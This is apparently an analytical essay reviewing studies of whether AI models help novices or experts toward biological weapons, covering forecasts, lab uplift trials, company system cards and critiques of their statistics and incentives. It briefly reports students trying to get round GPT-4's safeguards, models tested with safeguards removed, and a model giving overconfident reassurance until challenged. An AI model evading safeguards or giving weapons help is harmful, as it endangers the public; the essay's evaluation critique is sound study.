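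The institute asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% of the AI group did. By those figures, someone who had expected about a quarter of the AI group to succeed and then saw 5% should have cut their estimate by a little over half. The forecasters cut theirs by a third. Medians from separate questions can't be compared exactly, so this is only slight evidence that they clung to their earlier views.

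The 15 people who had predicted the trial best cut their median from 0.18% to 0.10%, so they started out less worried and moved further. Forecasters as a whole also reduced their estimates of novices' ability to produce a virus by much more than their estimates of an outbreak, as one would expect if they accepted the result but thought an outbreak depended on many other things. The nine who became more worried are harder to explain, since a null result alone shouldn't have that effect. They had also seen other people's forecasts by then, which may have raised the lowest estimates.

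### Forecasts that went the other way

The Forecasting Research Institute had already surveyed a different panel about AI and biological risk, made up of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

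Most of the panel thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If the panel was right about what the score would mean, the risk had already increased fivefold. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, before telling them the trial's result, they put the risk at a median of 0.3%. Most had different specialties from the panel's members, the question was slightly different, and some may not have heard about o3's score. Still, there is no sign that they had uncritically accepted the alarming computer result and then resisted the reassuring laboratory one.

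The 1.5% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 panel's other answers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That ability should be far more worrying than a high score on a test, so the panel's figures are more useful as a guide to what worried the experts than as measurements of risk.

In the influenza scenario, the estimate dropped to 0.4% if the most advanced models stayed closed with stronger safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Open Philanthropy's grantees had been recommending similar restrictions since 2023. The institute's summary reports how much risk these measures might prevent but not how much research might be lost, an omission 1a3orn had complained about in earlier work.

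Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the institute, awarded it $10.08 million over three years in February 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, 2025). Open Philanthropy had earlier given $6.3 million, partly to "reduce existential risk", and it gave another $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts. Some of the institute's researchers also produced work that it assesses. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, and Emily Soice, who led the 2023 class exercise at MIT, both co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study.

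Despite these ties, the institute reported findings that pointed in opposite directions. It announced in 2025 that experts were underestimating AI and in 2026 that they had overestimated it, and both statements were accurate. A group that wanted only alarming news could have asked about outbreak risk and left out the trial forecasts, which made many biosecurity experts look bad.

### Back through the chat logs

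Some people took the null result of Active Site's trial as proof that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Nine months after Active Site published the trial, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to settle the question in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which offers an explanation based on the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks.

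They concentrated on molecular cloning. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way of joining them. This step is done in silico, so a language model ought to be good at it. Active Site had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Since only 12 of them completed the task, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the lab bench.

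But Active Site had accepted any request that included the right pieces, even if the participant also asked for several wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong joining method. That left 29 with a workable plan. The 12 successes were 41% of these 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

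Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to mistakes by the models. They think a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that AI often recommended the wrong sequences for cloning. The recount shows how many people may have failed for that reason.

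The 41% is a best case, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how the others would have done in the lab with a workable plan. People who chose the right DNA were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group, well above the 18% with the internet alone. The number who completed all three core tasks would not have doubled, though, unless more of them had also succeeded at cell culture and virus production.

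A count of failures in the AI group also can't explain the lack of uplift by itself, because the internet-only group had to choose the same DNA without a model's help and slightly more of them succeeded. Either the models' advice was no better than a web search, or it was better and the AI group lost that advantage in the lab. Applying the same recount to both groups would show which is true.

### Useful diagnosis or special treatment

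There is a good case that this work was useful, because anyone who relies on the null result to judge a 2026 model needs to know why novices failed. If they lack manual skill, better models may not help them much, but if a model gave them the wrong answer, the next model may fix the problem. Repeating the study could also test the explanation. The forecasters who had learned the 2025 result expected only 7% of AI users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the models' mistakes, the 2026 figure could well be higher.

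The recount also gave people reason to doubt computer tests. SecureBio's virology test had shown o3 outscoring nearly all the experts, and o3 was one of the models in Active Site's trial. Yet about half of the people with AI who got as far as requesting materials went into the laboratory without a workable plan. A group that only wanted to make those models look dangerous would have kept the original figure of 56, which suggested that AI had been excellent at the computer step.

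However, the researchers chose to recount the results after they knew the trial had found no benefit. If the AI group had done much better, SecureBio might have seen no reason to spend months checking whether the successes came from luck, prior education or an easy marking scheme. Its own study with Scale AI had a small pool of novices and an overstated headline figure, so it would have been a good candidate for similar checks.

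Both readings can be true, because researchers can scrutinize results they dislike more closely than others and still find real errors. The recount should be judged by the notebooks. The decision to do it fits the researchers' shared beliefs quite well, but it is weaker evidence of pressure from donors, because people who had spent years worrying about AI and biology would have wanted to explain this result whoever paid them.

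### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

SecureBio had also challenged the usual sceptical interpretation about a week earlier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure may take years. They think the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is risky.

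As evidence that these skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part in an international genetic engineering competition each year. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence about someone working alone. Active Site's trial is more informative about that case. Most of its novices who had only the internet managed pipetting and cell culture, which supports the claim about basic skills, but very few completed all three core tasks.

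If Jia and colleagues are right, novices are more dangerous than people assume, but AI may not be the reason. If people can learn a skill from videos in a few weeks, a chatbot can't help them much. Their argument therefore supports raising estimates of biological risk in general more than estimates of AI uplift.

The same problem affects *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper that came out in two versions. It argued that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. Its main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for a 2011 bombing without scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, reports that Brent and McKelvey consider Breivik's chemistry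 more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

Breivik is a good example of a determined amateur who overcame a lack of training, but he did it with the internet, more than a decade before chatbots could have helped him. He was also picked as an example because he succeeded, so his case can't be used to estimate how many people tried something similar and gave up.

Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance. They did not compare the models with a search engine or ask novices to follow the advice. Their test therefore shares a weakness with the 2023 hackathon, where researchers who knew what to ask got more from a model than the participants did. Active Site's novices had newer models without safety filters, but the models still misled many of them about cloning.

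In June 2025 Brent and McKelvey supported better tests but warned that the window for introducing them "may have already closed". RAND published the final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on December 31, 2025. According to its public summary, the conversations demonstrate that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. That claim goes well beyond what three sets of conversations can establish. Active Site's result came out two months later, so Brent and McKelvey could not have responded to it.

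RAND's 2024 study had found that chatbots "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack, according to RAND's summary. RAND thus published opposite conclusions within two years, with large grants from the same donor. The models improved between the studies, but the methods also changed, from a randomised exercise with a control group to conversations without one. RAND's public summary names no sponsor for the later paper. RAND's institutional grants make both studies safety-backed, so those grants cannot explain why one was reassuring and the other alarming. The differences in method and in the researchers' beliefs about tacit knowledge explain it better.

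### Criticism of alarming evidence

Some people in the same circles have criticised evidence that pointed towards danger. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about tests for this risk. Ho and Berg wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that accepts money from large AI companies.

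Ho and Berg concluded that the biological tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Sets of questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had reached the top scores on most of the public sets. Ho and Berg thought that a low score on such a set would be reassuring but that a high one was ambiguous, because real laboratory work is much messier. They therefore held alarming results to a stricter standard than reassuring ones.

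Ho and Berg also complained that companies had not explained the other tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. In one Anthropic test, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement. A fivefold improvement would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not said whether they could. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy might be necessary to avoid helping attackers, but they doubted that it explained omissions like this one.

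Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precautions were "largely justified". The tests had not established whether the danger was real, but Ho and Berg considered it plausible. This is a reasonable policy for someone who would rather accept unnecessary safeguards than risk a catastrophe. It also means that weak evidence of danger and weak evidence of safety lead to the same recommendation. A reader who thought restrictions did more harm than Ho and Berg believed could accept all their criticisms and still oppose the safeguards.

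Ho and Berg published their article before anyone knew Active Site's result, so it helps in judging later reactions to that result. They called for laboratory trials but warned that a trial could exaggerate uplift if its tasks were too easy or if it supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They also warned that it could understate uplift if it was too short or if its participants were less determined than a terrorist. Both warnings apply to Active Site's trial. People who said afterwards that the trial might understate uplift were therefore raising a legitimate concern that predated the result, but mentioning only that concern would be one-sided.

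Ho and Berg's criticism was shallower than SecureBio and RAND's work on the null result, mainly because they could read only what the companies chose to publish, while Rodriguez and colleagues had transcripts and notebooks. The most open studies get the closest scrutiny, which could make a careful null result look shakier than a warning that comes with little published evidence. Ho and Berg were also not entirely outsiders, since they thanked Righetti and SecureBio's Jasper Götting for comments on a draft and named SecureBio and RAND among the groups whose tests readers might trust more than a company's own.

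The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, has also been wary of exaggeration. In *Report launch*, which introduced the Centre's earlier report on AI and biological weapons, Nelson and Rose warned that people might overstate the threats as well as overlook them. Rose and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a report on AI's near-term effect on biological misuse. Righetti later cited it as part of a debate between experts who think future AI might make attacks more likely and others who consider such talk speculative. Nelson and Rose's warning does not fit the idea that everyone who studies catastrophic risks wants to raise alarm. Whether it also counts against the capture hypothesis depends on how much of the Centre's money came from safety donors.

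### A threshold set before the result

Righetti is the clearest case of someone who stated in advance what would worry them. His 2025 report for GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to turn test results into estimates of risk. GovAI was one of the groups whose Open Philanthropy funding 1a3orn had criticised. The report considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic.

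Righetti's model starts with the number of people with various levels of scientific training. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would escape detection and how many would try in a given year. Finally, it estimates the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of people who would die. Few of these quantities are well known, so Righetti relied on past attacks, comparisons with other fields and expert judgement.

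He estimated a 0.15% yearly chance of such an epidemic without further help from AI. This would rise to 1.0% if AI passed two thresholds and nobody took further precautions. AI would pass the first if, in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus. It would pass the second if it helped people produce attack plans that a panel like RAND's would judge satisfactory. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure was 0.15% to 13%, so the low end was the same as his central estimate of the starting risk.

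Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI's extra help and 0.6% with it. GovAI published these estimates beside Righetti's own. He also consulted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar known for stressing how hard it is to make biological weapons. The reviewers' agreement should not be given too much weight, because they had seen his analysis. The institute's forecasts are not independent support either, since Righetti worked on those too.

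Active Site's trial did not come close to the first threshold. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for AI's effect on completing the core tasks, so an improvement of 10 points is unlikely. The trial still could not rule out a doubling, because doubling a success rate of 6.6% would add less than 7 points. The participants were mostly undergraduates rather than graduates, but their task was also easier, because the harmless virus in the trial is generally simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* On the second threshold, RAND's judges had found none of the 2023 teams' plans satisfactory.

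Righetti, whose earlier work had warned of danger, accepted much of this in a later post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He wrote that the trial suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had thought based on computer tests alone. He added that a larger effect in a future trial, such as 15 percentage points, would change that assessment.

His explanation of why laboratory trials and computer tests disagree was less balanced. He noted that trials could err in either direction, but he developed only the possibility that they underestimate what AI can do. He pointed out, for instance, that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models spot problems. He gave less space to the advantages that Active Site's novices had and an attacker would lack, such as a fully equipped laboratory. That emphasis is to be expected from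 someone concerned about future models, and readers have reason to correct for it.

Righetti mainly proposed running such trials about twice a year, because companies release models faster than anyone can test them in a laboratory. Developers released four leading models during Active Site's trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, so Righetti thought skilled staff were a bigger obstacle than money. He also wanted trials with experts, whom AI might help differently than novices.

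He urged companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since building them takes months. But he treated building safeguards and relying on them as separate decisions, and asked companies to consider in advance which results would trigger their use. A company that followed this advice could have its strictest safeguards ready and still cite a null result as a reason not to use them.

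## Studies run by AI companies

AI companies choose their models' safeguards largely based on tests they run or pay for, and they have a larger financial stake in the results than any charitable donor does.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

In January 2024, OpenAI published the first large trial by an AI company, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The trial included 50 experts, who had biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five computer-based tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack. Gryphon Scientific, which had also worked on Anthropic's 2023 tests and RAND's exercise, wrote the tasks. The specialists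 who marked the answers did not know who had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not save either group any time. OpenAI judged that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

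The experts and students used different versions of the model, so the larger gains among experts may not mean that AI helps experts more than beginners. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous requests directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. An automated search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

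The marking scheme could also have hidden some of the benefit of GPT-4. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so, as Walsh pointed out, a person who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Although this scheme makes sense for judging a plan that fails if its first step fails, it is a poor measure of how much people learned from GPT-4.

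### Whether the statistics hid an effect

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued soon afterwards that OpenAI had found a real effect and then removed it with the wrong statistical method, the Bonferroni correction. This correction guards against false alarms when researchers run many tests by dividing the significance cut-off by the number of tests. Without it, 50 tests at the usual cut-off of 0.05 would produce two or three significant results on average even if AI made no difference. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 tests. If it corrected for all of them, a result would have needed a P-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

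Marcus thought this correction for multiple tests was needless because the study had one obvious question, whether people with AI were more accurate. OpenAI conceded part of the point, writing in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It didn't specify whether this applied to the experts or the students. With 25 people in each group, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant in OpenAI's one-sided test only if the standard deviation of their scores was about half a point or less, which is implausibly small on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points. The footnote must therefore refer to the experts, or to both groups combined.

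The correction made a small study much less sensitive. If GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, a single one-sided test with 25 people in each group would detect it about 54% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.001, the chance falls to about 8%. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects and that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, but it still led with the corrected result.

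Marcus was right about the main test, but two of his other arguments claimed too much. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results were not independent, like the steps in Active Site's trial. He also suggested that GPT-4 made experts four times as likely to succeed on one task, because 4 of 25 succeeded with it and 1 of 25 without. Fisher's exact test gives a 17% chance of a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 if it made no difference. Marcus had also picked this task out of the five after seeing the results, which corrections like Bonferroni's are meant to guard against.

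GPT-4 without safeguards most likely helped experts write somewhat more accurate answers. The data don't put a tight upper limit on the benefit, so "at most a mild uplift" is too confident. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from about 0 to 1.7 points. Nobody has established how many points on this scale would make an attack more likely to succeed.

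Semafor quoted the technology site Gizmodo as suggesting that OpenAI was trying to ease policymakers' worries. The choice of statistics fits that motive, but a company trying to hide the effect would be unlikely to publish the footnote or write that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability" to get information about biological threats. Marcus himself guessed that the mistake was innocent. RAND researchers with AI-safety funding also drew too much reassurance from a small null result that same month, so a commercial motive isn't needed to explain the error.

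### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has published the longest series of trials. Early in 2025 it reported that novices who used one of its models wrote slightly better attack plans than novices who didn't, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The next trial, of Claude Opus 4, showed a much larger gain.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two firms that supply contract workers to AI companies provided the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme. Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024, so these company trials drew on a small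 pool of specialists.

The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. With only nine people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the 38-point gain would run from about 18 to 58 points. Even the low end would be a substantial improvement in planning, though participants did not have to make anything.

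The ratio of 2.5 was half the fivefold level that Anthropic considered a serious concern. The company still applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards because, according to its *System card* (2025), it could not rule out the danger they were meant to address. On the day of the release, Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model had been better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons.

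After Anthropic had assumed that its models might help beginners, it tested whether they could help experts. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a virology trial aimed at the next safety level up. Biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone, but still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable.

In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level participants, those with the model averaged 64% and those with only the internet averaged 37%, a statistically significant difference. Hugobowne's summary of the system card, in *Section 2*, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per person with Mythos Preview, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial, graders judged no plan for a catastrophic attack to be both greatly improved by the model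 and likely to succeed.

The ratios fell from 2.5 to 1.97 to 1.7 as the models improved, probably because the later participants were experts, who do better without AI and so have less room to improve. When the control group scores 37%, even a perfect score with AI gives a ratio of only 2.7. The count of critical failures is more useful because it compares models on the same work, but it does not show steady progress either. People made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which could easily happen by chance in a small trial.

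### Fewer comparisons with people who lack AI

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of potentially catastrophic weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

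The evidence behind these decisions has changed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. In one of the main human tests of Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, a defensive task that stood in for weapons work. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease.

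The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that a generalist with AI can come close to a specialist with AI. All five teams had the model, so the study does not show how far either would have got with the internet alone. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge this, as some of Active Site's novices may have.

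Anthropic also asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different opinions, removing one person could change a median a lot.

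Earlier documents had reported serious flaws in every plan, but these specialists rated the scenarios as largely feasible. Their rating is more worrying, though they were judging scenarios they had produced themselves. Anthropic's own science fellows also used the model to try to design a dangerous agent, and raters considered their plans only marginally feasible. The testers said the model made errors of scale, guessed at figures and offered too much reassurance until someone challenged it. People who knew enough to question its advice caught more of the mistakes.

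Anthropic reached the same decision in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

One exercise in the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 produced both an alarming figure and a reassuring one, according to results quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Since the teams had 16 hours, or two working days, this implies that they worked about seven times as fast with the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may mostly have helped the teams produce impractical plans faster.

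The 15 days were an estimate, because nobody timed a team without the model. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had probably not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's decision. Without an answer in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have accepted a score of 5 or 6 as proof of danger or found another reason to wait.

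### Less detail from Meta and Google

Meta tested its open model Llama 3 before releasing it in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta reported no significant uplift and judged the risk from releasing the model to be low. It did not publish the teams' scores, so readers cannot tell whether the two groups did equally well or the trial was too small to detect a difference.

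For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta said it had run another trial of novices but gave no results or numbers. That July, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial, Anthropic's, and none for six other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list evidently left out OpenAI's GPT-4 study and Meta's Llama 3 trial, perhaps because they had tested older models.

In late 2025, Google had experts try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google often described a test in its report and called it useful without giving the result. He found the same fault less often in Anthropic's system card, which was much longer.

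### Precaution is not a measurement

A company's decision to add safeguards is weaker evidence of bio uplift than it seems. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its "High" risk category for biology. OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. In July it put ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, in that category. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

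Five months later, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI still described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. The company had therefore applied the "High" label before it thought the danger had clearly arrived. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a set of questions about laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%. This doesn't make the safeguards a mistake, but the "High" label reflects OpenAI's caution rather than trial evidence that AI helps novices.

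Anthropic likewise assumes that Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold, because it finds it hard to say with full confidence whether the model does. It has also said that it may spend less time on the question once the relevant safeguards are in place. This saves effort but gives the company less reason to determine how much its models help beginners.

A model can stay below a threshold and still help attackers, so a below-threshold finding isn't a null result. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only that the model had stayed below the threshold would have been accurate but would have omitted this more important finding.

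### What the companies stand to gain

A company gains from a reassuring result because it suggests that fewer safeguards are needed, and safeguards annoy paying customers. Biology filters also block students, doctors and drug researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons.

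Alarming results can also make a model look powerful and support rules that burden smaller rivals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since its call for "pacing the frontier". Evidence of danger strengthens the case for such limits. The company may also sincerely want them, and readers can't tell that motive from a commercial one by looking at its trials.

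Safeguards let a company have some of both benefits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can therefore sell the model even after finding that it could help beginners. A finding that it had reached CB-2 would probably cost Anthropic more, so the company has a stronger commercial interest in a low result at that higher threshold.

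Meta, by contrast, could not have answered an alarming result about Llama 3 or Llama 4 by adding filters, because users of an open model can remove them. It would have had to choose between keeping the model closed and releasing it despite the warning. If company interests shape findings, Meta should have reported the most reassuring results of the three companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI could report alarming results and still release their models once they had filters that worked reasonably well.

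### Interests or better models

The published comparisons fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that newer models help people more.

| Model | Date | Participants | Result compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 50 experts | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 50 students | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Teams of two | No significant difference, no scores |
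| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | 63% against 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | PhD-level biologists | 1.97 times as high |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 33 PhD-level participants | 64% against 37% |

Both trials from 2024 found little or no gain, and all three from 2025 and 2026 found large gains. But Anthropic ran all three later trials, so the table cannot separate the effect of the company from that of the date. Only a trial that gave the same tasks to users of different companies' models could separate the two. Active Site used models from three companies, but it let each participant use all of them.

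Changes within a company are more informative, because its general interests change less than its models do. OpenAI played down the uplift from GPT-4 in January 2024, then warned about its coming models in June 2025. Anthropic had been warning about biological weapons since 2023, yet in early 2025 it still reported that the benefit was slight and that even the best plan would have failed. Both companies had applied stricter safeguards by that summer, within about two months of each other. It is hard to explain Anthropic's early 2025 findings by a simple desire for alarming results, or OpenAI's later warning by a simple desire for reassuring ones.

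However, OpenAI's interests may have changed along with its models. A warning does a company less harm once it has built filters and can release a model behind them. OpenAI might also have followed Anthropic's lead to avoid looking careless. The shift is therefore weaker evidence of honest measurement than it would be if only the models had changed.

Anthropic has also published several results that showed little or no improvement between models, which is hard to explain if it mainly wanted to advertise. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5, and sometimes less helpful. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% that September. Both scores are far above the expert average of 22%, but they had almost stopped rising. A sceptic could answer that such results are convenient for a company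 that wants to stay below the CB-2 threshold.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that model ability matters and little evidence that company interests distort the measured results. Those interests probably have more effect on what companies publish. Meta had the most to lose from a bad result and published the least about its trials, although Google, which doesn't release the weights of its leading Gemini models, also published few results.

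### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's GPT-4 study is still the most open of the company trials. OpenAI reported results by task and offered data for download, which let critics argue over the analysis. But it withheld the list of tasks and the full marking scheme for security reasons, so readers have to trust that the tasks were realistic and that the marks measured something important.

Companies can also run trials without disclosing them. Transformer reported in early 2026 that leading AI companies were investing in their own laboratory trials. These would fill the biggest gap in the companies' evidence, which consists almost entirely of written plans and answers. But unless the trials are publicly registered, outsiders won't know whether a missing result was withheld because it was unwelcome or is just late.

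Small changes to a test can also affect the results. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test in 2026 to work with newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic disclosed both sets of figures and said the differences were not meaningful. That is surely right, and a few points on this test are not enough to rank models.

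Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA sellers' screening, because high scores may not mean that the designs would work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, which is a reassuring result, so dropping the test is slight evidence against the idea that the company keeps whichever measures suit its business.

The change to the CB-2 threshold is harder to defend. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop new kinds of weapon, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new definition among the changes to its safety policy. The company said its models do not meet the new threshold but acknowledged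 that they may give relevant attackers significant help. A model that gives significant help would seem to meet the old threshold.

One argument for the new wording is that "significantly help" is vague enough for two honest assessors to disagree about almost any model, while replacing a world-leading specialist is a more definite ability. But Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether AI can replace experts and ignores other ways it could help someone develop a weapon. For example, a model that made an existing expert team twice as productive might fall outside it. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed the definition as its models were getting close to the limit. When Active Site loosened a standard after its trial, its assessors were blinded, but Anthropic's staff knew which models the new definition would affect.

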